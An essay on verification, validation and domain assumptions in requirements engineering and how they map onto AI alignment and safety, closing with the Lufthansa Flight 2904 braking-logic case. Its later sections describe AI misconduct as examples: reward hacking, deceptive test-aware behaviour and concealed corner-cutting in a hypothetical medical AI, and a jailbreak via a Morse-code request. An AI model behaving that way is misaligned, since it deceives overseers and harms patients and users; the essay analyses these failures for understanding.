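# Failures that fall between specifying the right goal and building the system right

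## Validation, verification and the assumptions that connect them

In verification, engineers check that a design or program satisfies the problem as they have stated it. In validation, they check that statement and its assumptions against what people need and what the world is like. A system can pass every verification test and still fail its users, sometimes for reasons that are hard to classify as either a wrong goal or a faulty build.

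*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a draft textbook chapter, gives the example of a building that should admit only authorised people. A lock cannot detect authority, so the designers give each authorised person a password and program the lock to open when somebody types a valid one. This works in an office, where people are used to remembering passwords and keeping them private. It fails in a care home for the elderly, where residents forget their passwords and borrow one another's, because a valid password is no longer evidence of who is at the door. The program has no bug, and the goal is still right for the care home, but the designers wrongly assumed that the residents would remember their passwords and keep them private.

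### Boehm's two questions

The software engineer Barry Boehm gave the distinction its best-known form in 1984. The question for verification is "Am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "Am I building the right product?" AI researchers still use nearly the same words. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 scientists, officials and company staff, includes both questions in its glossary, where the entry for validation covers the needs of users, developers and society.

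Boehm also gave longer definitions, which lecture slides from UC Irvine reproduce, and these are narrower than the slogans. Verification compares the output of each development phase with the requirements from the previous phase. Validation checks that the finished software complies with the software requirements. Suppose the requirements document for the lock contained only one requirement, that a valid password opens the door. The lock would pass validation under the longer definition but fail it under the slogan. Software that complies with a wrong document is also wrong, and only asking whether it is the right product gives anyone a reason to look beyond the document.

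Even that question is vague about where to look. The lock was the right product for an office. The designers could have interviewed the care home's managers at length about what they wanted and still not learned that the residents swap passwords.

### Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who worked together on requirements at AT&T Bell Laboratories in the 1990s, gave the account that most of the field now builds on. Their 1997 article "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" states it most fully. Zave has summarized its message by saying that the environment is the only thing that matters for requirements.

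Jackson and Zave use "environment" to mean the part of the world in which people will install the machine and judge its effects. The machine is the computer and the software that the developers supply. A requirement is a condition in the environment, such as unauthorised people staying outside, and one can usually state it without mentioning a computer. The machine meets the environment only at events and states that belong to both, such as a key going down on a keypad or a bolt sliding back, which Jackson and Zave call shared phenomena. A specification describes only what the machine must do at those points, such as releasing the bolt when someone enters a valid password.

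That leaves a gap between the two, because the lock cannot detect who is typing, whether they are authorised to be there, or whether they hold the door for a friend. Engineers bridge the gap with domain assumptions, which are statements about the environment that they take to be true whether or not anyone builds the machine. For the lock, they assume that authorised people receive passwords, remember them and keep them secret.

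*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) illustrates the idea with a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying and everybody who has paid to be able to enter. The software can register a coin in the slot and a push on the barrier, and can send signals to lock and unlock the barrier, but it cannot register a visitor going in. So "entries never exceed payments" is a requirement but cannot serve as a specification, because it mentions an event the software takes no part in. Jackson and Zave also say that a specification may constrain only events the software controls, which rules out making visitors insert coins, and may depend only on what has already happened.

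What gets the engineer from the requirement to something a programmer can use is a pair of facts about the turnstile. First, every entry follows a push, and the next visitor cannot push until the last one has gone through, so entries never outnumber pushes. Second, nobody can push a locked barrier. Write *c* for the number of coins so far, *p* for pushes and *e* for entries. Suppose the software keeps the barrier locked whenever *p* equals *c*, and the lock always closes before the next visitor can push. Then *p* never rises above *c*, and

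*e* ≤ *p* ≤ *c*

which gives the zoo its first requirement. The software counts only coins and pushes, both of which it can register. But the conclusion about entries depends on how the barrier moves, and no amount of care in the programming would rescue it if the barrier let two people through on one push.

### The satisfaction argument

Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, a survey of Jackson's contributions, calls this kind of reasoning a satisfaction argument. Its general form is short:

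D, S ⊢ R

D stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The turnstile symbol between them means "entails". If the world is as D describes it and the machine behaves as S describes, then R will hold in the world. The course slides *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) call this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses E, for environment, where others use D or K.

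Jackson insists that this is an entailment, not an implication. The implication "if D and S, then R" would be another claim about the environment, and someone would have to check whether it was true. An entailment lets one deduce R from D and S without any further knowledge of the environment. Everything the argument assumes about the environment must therefore appear in D, where someone who knows the building or the barrier can read it and object. Van Lamsweerde's version of the formula also requires the premises to be consistent with each other, because contradictory premises entail anything.

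D and R both describe the environment, and they can be worded identically. "Only authorised people know a valid password" could state what is true or what people want to be true. Jackson and Zave distinguish the two with terms from grammar. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which condenses the 1997 article, defines an indicative statement as one that describes the environment as it would be "without or in spite of the machine". An optative statement describes the environment as people would like the machine to make it. Domain assumptions are indicative, while requirements and specifications are optative.

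Jackson and Zave label each description's mood instead of relying on the verb, partly because the mood changes. Once a system works, the sentences that expressed wishes state facts. Jackson's article adds that the indicative statements have to describe the environment as it will be after the machine arrives, and machines change environments. Jackson mentions traffic patterns and human habits as especially hard to predict, and a wrong prediction leaves the engineer with a false assumption in D. For example, the assumption that residents don't share passwords may hold only until they are issued passwords.

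Another reason assumptions about people fit the scheme awkwardly is that they can be either descriptions or instructions. Van Lamsweerde separates "handbrakes are never used below temperatures of –50°", which is a guess about the world, from "the driver shall press the acceleration pedal if he/she wants to start", which is closer to an instruction. The machine cannot enforce the instruction, but a training course or a manual might. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) records a disagreement here: van Lamsweerde treats assumptions as mostly prescriptive, while Zave and Jackson count them as descriptive domain knowledge. A designer who writes "users keep their passwords secret" may be reporting a fact about users or giving them an order, and if it is an order, someone has to make sure they obey it. If the sentence goes into D without anyone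 checking which it is, that job can easily go unassigned.

Engineers can also rely on fewer assumptions in D by making the machine do more. Godfrey and colleagues use the example of a traffic light. The specification is that crossing directions never get a green light at the same time, and the requirement is that crossing traffic doesn't collide. Meeting the specification guarantees the requirement only if drivers obey the law and cars work properly. In their slides, Godfrey and colleagues ask students how to do without that assumption, and suggest steel walls that rise out of the road on red, or a traffic light that controls the cars by radio. Both would work, but both still assume working hardware and electricity. Designers keep the assumption about electricity where power cuts are rare, but where they are common, the specification might include a battery to flash the lights red in every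 direction. Godfrey and colleagues advise considering each assumption separately, and comparing how likely it is to fail and how serious the consequences would be with the cost of guarding against that failure.

Some requirements have no specification until someone changes the environment. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot detect which passenger pressed which button, so no program could meet this requirement.

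### Four checks

From this account Easterbrook derives four checks, where Boehm had two questions.

1. The program, running on a particular computer, satisfies its specification.
2. The specification, together with the domain assumptions, yields the requirements.
3. The engineers have found and understood all the relevant requirements.
4. The engineers have found and understood all the relevant domain assumptions, and the assumptions are true.

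Checks 1 and 2 are verification, and checks 3 and 4 are validation. The care-home lock passes the first two because it opens only for valid passwords, which keeps strangers out if people keep their passwords secret. It fails check 4, as does an airliner in another of Easterbrook's examples. The airliner's reverse thrust depended on an assumption about when its wheels would turn.

The checks differ greatly in how completely anyone can do them. Given a precise specification and full knowledge of the computer, check 1 is objective, and engineers increasingly automate it through testing and formal proof, though complex software can have too many combinations of conditions to test them all. Check 2 could be just as objective if people wrote down the requirements and assumptions with the same precision, but that is hard and perhaps expensive. Easterbrook remarks that engineers usually do this check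 by hand, if they do it at all.

Easterbrook calls checks 3 and 4 subjective by their very nature, because two people may disagree about what the real requirements are or whether an assumption is true. The word suits check 3 better than check 4. Whether the residents of a care home share passwords is a matter of fact, and a designer could settle it by spending an afternoon there. Check 4 is so hard to finish because of the words "all the relevant". Jackson observes that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions and special cases. A designer who has confirmed ten assumptions therefore can't be sure that there isn't another.

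A successful proof does not show that its assumptions about the environment are true. According to Godfrey and colleagues, an engineer who cannot prove D, S ⊢ R should suspect that the requirements are incorrect or unreasonable, that the system doesn't do enough, or that the engineer isn't assuming enough about the environment. Adding an assumption is the easiest repair, since it takes only a sentence and can only make the proof easier, but it doesn't change the environment itself. Van Lamsweerde warns that fatal errors may come from false assumptions inside correct derivations.

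The line between checks 3 and 4 is also less firm than it looks in the list, because the classification of a failure can depend on how a term is defined. In the version of the turnstile problem that Godfrey and colleagues teach, the requirement is that nobody enters the park without paying, and one of the domain assumptions is that the fence is too tall to jump. A visitor who gets in by climbing the fence shows that this assumption is false, so the failure belongs to check 4. Jackson and Zave, however, define an entry as an event in which a visitor pushes the barrier fully home. By that definition the climber never entered, so every assumption is still true and entries still don't exceed payments, even though the climber got in without paying. If that counts as a failure, it belongs to check 3, because the stated requirement was too narrow.

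### Emergent requirements, misread environments and interface gaps

Three kinds of failure fit badly into a scheme with room only for wrong goals and faulty builds.

An emergent requirement is one that becomes apparent only when people combine the parts of a system, test it or use it. Easterbrook gives the example of a user who sees an early prototype and at once thinks of new things she would like it to do. Check 3 covers such a requirement in principle, but nobody could have checked for it at the start, because the want did not yet exist or the person who had it did not know. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) explains Zave and Jackson's position that requirements engineering is complete once the engineer has found assumptions and a specification that together satisfy the requirements, and that the remaining work is largely technical implementation. Easterbrook, by contrast,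 thinks that engineers should never treat the problem statement as fixed, since delivering the system changes the problem. The two views are compatible if "complete" means complete for a given set of requirements, but they differ on how long such a set can be expected to last.

A misread environment is a failure in which the designers, or the system itself, rely on a false domain assumption. Van Lamsweerde's example is a car that automatically releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator and wants to start moving. Air conditioning also makes the engine speed up, so on a hot day the controller can meet its specification and still release the brake when the driver does not intend to move.

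An interface gap is a failure in which two parts, teams or organisations rely on different understandings of what passes between them. Jackson cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator on the control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open. The indicator registered whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve, not the valve's position. Jackson traces the mistake to the lack of a designation for "shut", meaning an explicit rule for recognising what the term refers to in the world. He explains that such mistakes survive review because readers infer the meaning of an undefined term from context, and when a statement seems false they adjust the meaning instead of correcting the statement.

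A defender of the traditional distinction can fairly reply that each kind of failure already falls under one of Easterbrook's four checks. Emergent requirements go under check 3 and misread environments under check 4. Jackson himself describes the valve indicator as a requirement that someone implemented wrongly, which would make it an ordinary verification failure, although the cause he gives is a missing definition, not a wiring mistake. This reply rebuts the claim that validation and verification, fully spelled out, omit these failures. It is a much weaker defense of the two slogans, or of the shorthand of wrong goal and faulty build, because the shorthand drops domain assumptions altogether. It also leaves open whether anyone could have carried out the relevant check before the failure.

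In artificial intelligence, the corresponding terms are alignment and safety. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its makers or users intend, and safe if it does not cause harm in use, whatever goal it pursues. Both terms also refer to the work of achieving these properties. Definitions of alignment vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), another version of the Singapore agenda, notes that much current research aims only at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists know little about what goals or values, if any, present systems have.

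## Whether alignment corresponds to validation and safety to verification

In the simplest mapping onto the engineers' terms, alignment would correspond to validation, since both concern whether the system has the right goal. Safety would correspond to verification, since both concern whether people can rely on the system as built. A misaligned AI would be like a well-made machine for the wrong job, and an unsafe AI like a badly made machine for the right job.

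Some published work supports this match. Adam Chlipala, in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, comes to AI from formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. He treats alignment and writing specifications as versions of one problem, and compares both to making a wish to a genie, who may grant the literal words and ignore what the wisher meant. A proof does not prevent this, because it helps only if it proves the right theorem. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, also discuss "aligning" an AI system's values with human ones under the heading of validity, their word for validation. Their examples of verification come from safety-critical engineering and include seL4, the core program of an operating system, which engineers checked mathematically against a formal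 specification to guard against crashes and unsafe operations.

If alignment corresponded exactly to validation and safety to verification, a team that had shown that a system was aligned and safe would also have validated and verified it, and would have nothing left to check.

### Outer and inner alignment

Alignment researchers commonly split their problem into outer and inner alignment, and only outer alignment looks like validation. The split arises because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. They choose an objective, a rule for scoring what the system does, and a training procedure adjusts the system so that it scores higher. Outer alignment is the match between the objective and what people want. Inner alignment is the match between the objective and what the trained system pursues. In *The technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes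 applies the same split to a hypothetical AI modelled on the brain. There, outer alignment means that the system's innate drives fire according to how well it is following its designer's intentions. Inner alignment concerns whether the system's attraction to the plans it imagines accurately reflects those drives.

Russell and colleagues give a simple case of outer misalignment. Someone tells a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot dumps the dirt on the floor, cleans it up and dumps it again. It is doing what the objective rewards, but the objective should have been about how clean the floor is.

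Suppose the designers correct this and reward the robot for a clean floor, but train it only in rooms where dirt gathers along the walls. The robot could learn to patrol the walls. It would score perfectly in training but leave the middle of a kitchen dirty, even though the objective was right. According to *The alignment problem*, a page of formal notes, Hubinger and colleagues formalized the general worry in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They were concerned with more capable systems. Training searches through many possible models, and some of those models may themselves search for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one the developers rewarded.

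*W* is what people want, *O* is the objective, and *M* is what the trained system pursues. Outer alignment means that *O* matches *W*, and inner alignment means that *M* matches *O*. If both hold, *M* matches *W* and the system is aligned. (Two errors could also cancel, so that *M* matched *W* although *O* did not, but this can't be relied on.) Checking *O* against *W* is validation. Checking *M* against *O* looks like verification, because it compares a finished product with a statement of what the product should do. Establishing alignment this way requires both checks.

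Inner misalignment resembles a verification failure but isn't quite one, because it is unclear what counts as the specification. If the specification is "keep the floor clean" in any room, the wall-following robot violates it, which is a verification failure. But if the specification covers only what the training procedure measured, the floor in the training rooms, the robot met it. The mistake was then to assume that dirt lies in the same places in other rooms, which is a validation failure.

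### The two-by-two test

Safety also involves both validation and verification. Before anyone can verify that a system avoids harm, someone has to list the hazards, or conditions in which it could cause harm. A system can pass every test based on that list and still hurt people through a hazard missing from it.

*Singapore Consensus*, the 2025 edition of the Singapore research agenda (Song, Xue and colleagues), describes several failures that help fill in a table of alignment and safety against validation and verification. The example of inner misalignment is again the robot.

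| | Validation: is the statement of what the system should do right? | Verification: does the system satisfy the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment** | Outer misalignment: developers train a chatbot to say things users approve of, and it learns to pander to their opinions. | Inner misalignment: designers reward a robot for a clean floor, and it learns to patrol the walls. |
| **Safety** | Missing hazard: the rules cover harmful requests, but a user splits a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. | Failed safeguard: a chatbot that should refuse to explain bomb-making does so when the request comes in Morse code. |

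Alignment does not correspond exactly to validation, or safety to verification, because inner misalignment is an alignment problem that falls under verification and a missing hazard is a safety problem that falls under validation. It would be hard to dismiss either as marginal. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, a forum post, divides alignment into "aimability", which is getting a system to do what its creators intend whether or not that is good, and "goalcraft", which is choosing goals that lead to good outcomes. It classes almost all technical alignment work as aimability. If that is right, most alignment researchers take the intention as given and work on getting a system to carry it out, which is closer to verification than to validation. Safety engineering, meanwhile, begins by listing hazards.

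The table's filled cells are enough to refute the one-to-one match, but they do not reveal any failure that validation and verification leave out. Engineers can state almost any property wrongly or fail to achieve it, so a row for fuel economy would be just as easy to fill.

### Safety as more than a reliable build

The claim that safety is verification conflicts with work in safety engineering. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that value alignment is a type of system requirement, because it expresses what some group of people wants from the system, while safety concerns the harm that can come from either meeting or failing to meet that requirement. A self-driving car that gets its passenger to the airport as fast as it can may be doing exactly what the passenger wants while endangering everyone else on the road. Khlaaf accuses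 AI developers of abdicating safety by equating it with whether a system meets its intent. Adding "cause no harm" to the intent would not be enough either, in Khlaaf's view, because complex systems with well-meant specifications still cause unforeseen harms, which someone has to look for.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a related complaint about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long used safety cases, and several AI developers have adopted the term. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues object that the AI versions mostly concern the decision to release a finished model, and that developers in effect call the model safe because they cannot find anything wrong with it. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions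 throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the argument. The work starts with identifying hazards and continues until the system is retired. The approach they criticise is close to treating safety as verification alone.

Russell and colleagues use a broader scheme than Boehm's, with four parts. Verification and validity correspond to Boehm's two questions. Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system. Control means keeping meaningful human control over the system once it is running, which they sum up as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" That question makes sense only if people can still keep a badly built system from doing harm. A robot with a serious fault and a dependable off switch may be safe enough in a room with an attentive owner, although it would fail verification. Control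 can also limit the damage from a wrong objective, provided the system does not resist correction.

Another reason to keep the words apart is that their meanings have changed. David Krueger, in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, recalls that researchers worried about human extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015, partly to gain legitimacy by including problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. "Alignment" then referred to the narrower problem of stopping a very capable system from pursuing goals at odds with those of its creators or of humanity. More recently, a researcher told Krueger that they worked on alignment and not on "that crazy safety stuff", roughly the reverse of what one might have heard five years earlier. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, finds no consensus on which research counts as AI safety.

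Krueger's second essay, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, distinguishes what an AI wants, which is the subject of alignment, from whether anyone can tell what it wants. Krueger calls the second problem assurance and thinks it may be much harder. Developers who call a model aligned mean that it seems aligned to them. Song and colleagues define assurance as the whole process of determining whether a system performs as intended, including specification, validation, design, implementation and verification. On this account, alignment and safety are properties of a system, while validation and verification are things people do to find out whether it has them. A model could be aligned before anyone had checked it. These properties are easy to confuse with activities because "alignment" and "safety" are also names for the work of achieving them.

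### False assumptions about the environment

The care-home lock failed because of a false assumption about residents and their passwords, which doesn't clearly count as either a wrong goal or a faulty build. Whether it counts as a validation failure depends on how broadly one defines validation.

Russell and colleagues give the general form of a theorem one might prove about an AI agent: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ (phi), then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ (psi). This is close to the satisfaction argument, D, S ⊢ R. The assumptions φ correspond to D and the agent's design to S. The requirements ψ correspond only roughly to R, because ψ describes what the agent does, whereas R describes how the world should be.

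An agent with such a proof can still fail in two ways. The assumption φ may be false in the real world, so that the agent violates ψ, or the agent may satisfy ψ and still behave in ways people find highly undesirable. Russell and colleagues add that the second failure has two possible sources. The requirement ψ may be wrong in itself, or it may be harmless as long as φ holds and become harmful only when φ fails. They point out that verifying ψ cannot rule out this failure, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

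They classify the vacuum cleaner as a case of a wrong requirement, but it could equally be a case of a false assumption. The amount of dirt collected would be a good measure of a clean floor if collected dirt never went back, and the designers may have assumed that it wouldn't. The robot makes that assumption false by emptying its container. Whether one calls this a bad ψ or a bad φ, the designers could have found the mistake by asking what the robot was able to do to the room.

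The article lists all of these failures under validity. This supports the main objection to the idea of a gap between the two engineering questions, which is that engineers do not need a third category because a misread environment is already a validation failure by the last of Easterbrook's four checks.

The objection succeeds as a defence of validation, but it makes the match with alignment worse, because alignment as researchers usually define it includes no check on domain assumptions. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) defines an AI as aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This narrow definition concerns the AI's motives and leaves out its knowledge and ability. Christiano counts an AI as aligned if it goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, even when H in fact prefers oranges. An aligned AI may also know too little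 about the world to see that an action has a bad side effect. Teaching it more would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

Christiano goes further and separates getting an AI to try to do the right thing from working out which thing is right. So one of the best-known definitions of alignment leaves out much of what Boehm's validation question covers, although an aligned AI would itself try to find out what its operator wants.

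An AI can mean well and reason correctly but have a false belief about where it is or what its actions will do. Such an AI is aligned in Christiano's sense, and it may also pass verification. Russell and colleagues observe that designers often know only part of the environment their system will work in, and that the practical course may then be to verify that it acts correctly given the knowledge it has. An AI that acts correctly on a false belief meets that standard. If it then hurts somebody, that is a safety failure, but safety then covers part of what validation is meant to check, which the one-to-one match does not allow. If it only brings back apples the operator didn't want, it has failed the operator without being misaligned or unsafe.

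One could keep the correspondence by defining alignment broadly enough to include the truth of the system's beliefs. Christiano grants that a broader definition would be defensible, but he prefers the narrow one because the broad one includes many problems that he considers less urgent and expects to need quite different techniques. That seems a fair reason, since a definition that covered every false belief would make checking a map for errors part of alignment research.

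Other AI researchers do treat domain assumptions separately, though not under the name of alignment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three components: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the outside world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The world model corresponds to D and the safety specification to R. Any guarantee is only as good as the world model, and Song and colleagues note that such models are still hard to build.

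Song and colleagues define validation more narrowly than Easterbrook does. In their glossary, validation means ensuring that the specification and the final system meet the needs of the user, developer or society, and verification means justifying the claim that the system meets its specification. They stress that these definitions only record how they use the words, but the definitions affect how they classify failures. For example, a self-driving car that learns to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave differently. By Easterbrook's checks, this is a false assumption about the other traffic, so it belongs under validation. Song and colleagues discuss it under verification, as a matter of testing whether a system stays reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Russell and Tegmark wrote the earlier article and helped plan the 2025 agenda, so the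 same researchers have put their names to both ways of classifying this kind of failure.

Either approach can work if somebody checks the assumption, but mixing them is dangerous. If a team treats validation as asking what people want, and then verifies the car only against a specification written for human traffic, it will not study the traffic at either stage.

### Verification without a complete specification

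Verification requires a specification to check against, and trained models often lack one. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (David Manheim, 2023) contrasts language models with metal rods. A manufacturer can rate a rod to bear a certain load for a certain time within a range of temperatures, and engineers can test it against those figures to decide whether it passes for a given use. For language models, Manheim wrote, there was "nothing like a specification" of what they should and should not do or where people could use them. He concluded that without a standard of safety, talk of verifying that a model is safe is meaningless.

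Several readers thought this went too far. One replied that a rod is just as strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for it. Another argued that if experts try hard to make a model do something dangerous and fail, that is some evidence about the model. Manheim agreed that a thing can be safe without anyone knowing it, and suggested weakening the title to say that if nobody can specify how a system might be unsafe, nobody can claim that it is safe in those ways. This version is easier to defend and still poses a problem for verification.

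Developers have since written long documents about how their models should behave, some of which they call constitutions, so "nothing like a specification" is no longer accurate. But a complete specification is still hard to write, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, explain why by comparing systems with different amounts of AI in them. Engineers who build a system for one purpose, such as logistics, can work out what harm it might do and how dependable it has to be. A general-purpose language model that can operate a computer may do almost any task that a person does at a desk, so correctness is hard to specify and check, and people often fall back on knowing it when they see it. Some hazards also arise when the system works well, such as when it helps someone make a biological weapon.

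Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that aligning opaque models is an intractable problem. They want engineers to stop pursuing "safe AI" and work on the safe use of AI, by surrounding untrusted models with independent checks and other safeguards. This would reduce how much depends on the model, but it would still require a specification, because a checker needs a standard for telling good outputs from bad ones. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that checking an AI's output will often take more AI. Song and colleagues are less pessimistic about alignment but agree about the present state of verification. They write that a formal proof gives a complete guarantee under its stated assumptions, but that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most capable models will behave.

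Chlipala is more hopeful about one part of the problem. Software runs in layers, and each layer relies on a specification of the one below. Suppose a program is written on the assumption that requesting the 101st item in a list of 100 returns a harmless default value. The compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, may follow a rule that such a request is undefined, which allows it to produce any behavior at all and even to remove the program's safety checks. Engineers could prove the program and the compiler correct, each by its own rules, and the combination would still fail because of this interface gap. Chlipala argues that if they instead prove the whole stack correct as a unit, the proof will fail wherever such a disagreement matters, and they will find it.

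After such a proof, people have to trust only the specifications at the two ends. The top one states the goal, which is what the system as a whole should do, and the bottom one states assumptions about how whatever lies beneath the proof behaves. Validation has to check both. Chlipala acknowledges that these proofs have so far assumed perfect knowledge of what the software runs on, whereas AI agents in the real world will have to cope with uncertainty.

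Incomplete specifications also explain why alignment failures can look like ordinary software bugs. In 2026 an engineer with long experience of testing chips and driverless cars argued that many of them are. Some are specification bugs, where the system did what its makers asked for and they had asked for the wrong thing. Others are closer to implementation bugs, where the makers stated the requirement clearly but training did not instil it reliably. The engineer illustrated the argument with an imaginary medical AI that goes wrong in six ways, running roughly from ignorance to concealment:

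1. It marks borderline symptoms as resolved because this earns reward and nobody has told it not to.
2. It is careful only when a doctor is present, because in training the doctors were there for the severe cases.
3. It prescribes an overpriced treatment that the reward favours, and believes the medical reasons it gives.
4. It cuts corners although it knows that this falls below the standard of care.
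5. It cuts corners and hides the fact wherever it expects somebody to check.
6. It has a hidden goal that persists from case to case, recognises when people are testing it, and adjusts its behaviour to mislead them.

The AI that wrongly marks symptoms as resolved has a plain specification bug, which a new rule would fix. The AI that is careful only around doctors had a correct reward, but its training failed to separate two explanations for the same behaviour. Testers could expose this failure by giving the AI severe cases with no doctor present. So even on an account that treats alignment largely as a problem of specification, some misalignments come from the way developers built the system. A system can also have a bug without being misaligned, as when a medical AI misses a rare disease because its training data included no cases of it.

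The engineer excludes the AI with the hidden goal because strategic deception differs from a bug. If an AI hides its shortcuts only where it expects a check, testers can often catch it by examining it in situations it had no reason to prepare for. That stops working if the AI behaves well whenever it thinks it might be under test. Engineers can assume that a lock or a turnstile does not know it is being tested, but that assumption is false for a deceptive AI, and a longer run of passed tests may only mean that the AI has become better at recognising them.

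## Lufthansa Flight 2904: a runway the software misread

Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw on 14 September 1993. Its spoilers and reverse thrust did not come on until about nine seconds after the first wheels touched down. Two of the 70 people on board died. According to van Lamsweerde, Michael Jackson used the A320's braking logic as an example in a 1995 book. Textbooks have repeated it as a case of a false domain assumption. Their version simplifies the aircraft's logic and focuses on a false assumption about the wheels, but the more important one was about the landing gear legs.

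### The landing

The official account is the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). Two captains were in the cockpit. One was flying the last leg of a check after a 90-day break, and the other was the instructor examining him.

On the approach, the pilots heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind's speed or direction. Lufthansa's manual allowed them to add up to 20 knots to their approach speed as a precaution, and they did so. The tower reported a wind that should have been a slight headwind, but a weather front was crossing the airport and the tower's data were late. When the aircraft touched down, it had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the permitted maximum of 10. At 50 feet, it had been flying at 159 knots, 29 above the reference speed for its weight.

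The pilot banked the aircraft to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first. The rest of the sequence comes from the flight recorder.

| Time (UTC) | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | Right main wheels touch |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | Nose wheel touches |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | Pilot selects full reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | Left main wheels touch |
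| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | Spoilers fully out |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | Full reverse thrust |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the left wheels touched. The aircraft hit an embankment ninety metres past the end of the runway and caught fire. The impact killed the instructor. A passenger whose injuries probably kept him in his seat died from the smoke.

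### Jackson's derivation

Thrust reversers direct an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. They must not do this in flight, but the control software has no direct way of sensing that an aircraft is on a runway. Easterbrook retells Jackson's solution in four statements:

- **R1 (requirement):** Enable reverse thrust only while the aircraft is moving on the runway, and disable it at all other times.
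- **S1 (specification):** Enable reverse thrust if and only if wheel pulses are on.
- **D1 (domain assumption):** Wheel pulses are on if and only if the wheels are turning.
- **D2 (domain assumption):** The wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

The pulses come from sensors on the wheels. S1, D1 and D2 form a chain, in which ⇔ means "if and only if":

reverse thrust enabled ⇔ pulses on ⇔ wheels turning ⇔ moving on the runway

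Dropping the two middle terms leaves R1, so the derivation is valid.

On a flooded runway, however, a tyre can aquaplane, which means it rides on a layer of water instead of gripping the surface. The aircraft is then moving on the runway while its wheels turn too slowly or not at all. If the wheels have stopped, D1 is still true because they produce no pulses, and the software still satisfies S1 because it keeps reverse thrust disabled without pulses. The three statements still imply R1, but D2 is now false, which is enough to leave a pilot on a runway without reverse thrust.

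D2 makes two claims. The first is that if the wheels are turning, the aircraft is on a runway. This claim is needed to keep reverse thrust off in the air. The second is that if the aircraft is moving on a runway, its wheels are turning. This claim is needed to make reverse thrust available after landing. Aquaplaning on a wet runway makes only the second claim false.

Read strictly, the "only while" in R1 forbids reverse thrust in the air but does not require it on the ground, so a reverser that never worked would satisfy R1. On that reading, the engineers would have left out a requirement, and the third of Easterbrook's four checks would have failed instead of the fourth. Easterbrook evidently means R1 to require reverse thrust on the ground too, since he blames D2 for the accident.

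### What the A320 checked

Reverse thrust on the real aircraft did not depend on wheel pulses. According to the Main Commission, the three braking systems had separate conditions:

- The ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift, extended if the shock absorbers on both main legs were compressed, which took at least 6,300 kg on each. They also extended if the wheels on both main legs were turning faster than the equivalent of 72 knots.
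- The thrust reversers deployed only if both shock absorbers were compressed. Wheel speed gave no alternative.
- The wheel brakes worked once the wheels on both legs reached 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated. (Elsewhere the report gives 72 knots for the brakes, but its technical description says that this threshold did not apply to them.)

The crew could not override the conditions for the spoilers or the reversers.

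The assumption that failed was therefore closer to "an aircraft rolling along a runway has at least 6.3 tonnes on each main leg". This aircraft rolled on its right and nose wheels for nine seconds. The sensors correctly detected that the left shock absorber was uncompressed. The mistake was treating an uncompressed leg as a sign that the aircraft had not landed.

Water matters less in this version than in the textbook one. The left wheels were in the air or barely touching the runway, so they had little to spin them, and the spoilers' wheel-speed condition would probably have failed even on a dry runway. But *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) describes the logic differently. In that account, one main wheel on the ground and turning at 72 knots would have triggered both the spoilers and reverse thrust, but aquaplaning stopped the right wheels from reaching that speed.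 According to the University of Bielefeld, Leyman had been responsible for A320 landing-gear engineering at British Aerospace, so the disagreement is hard to dismiss as a mistake.

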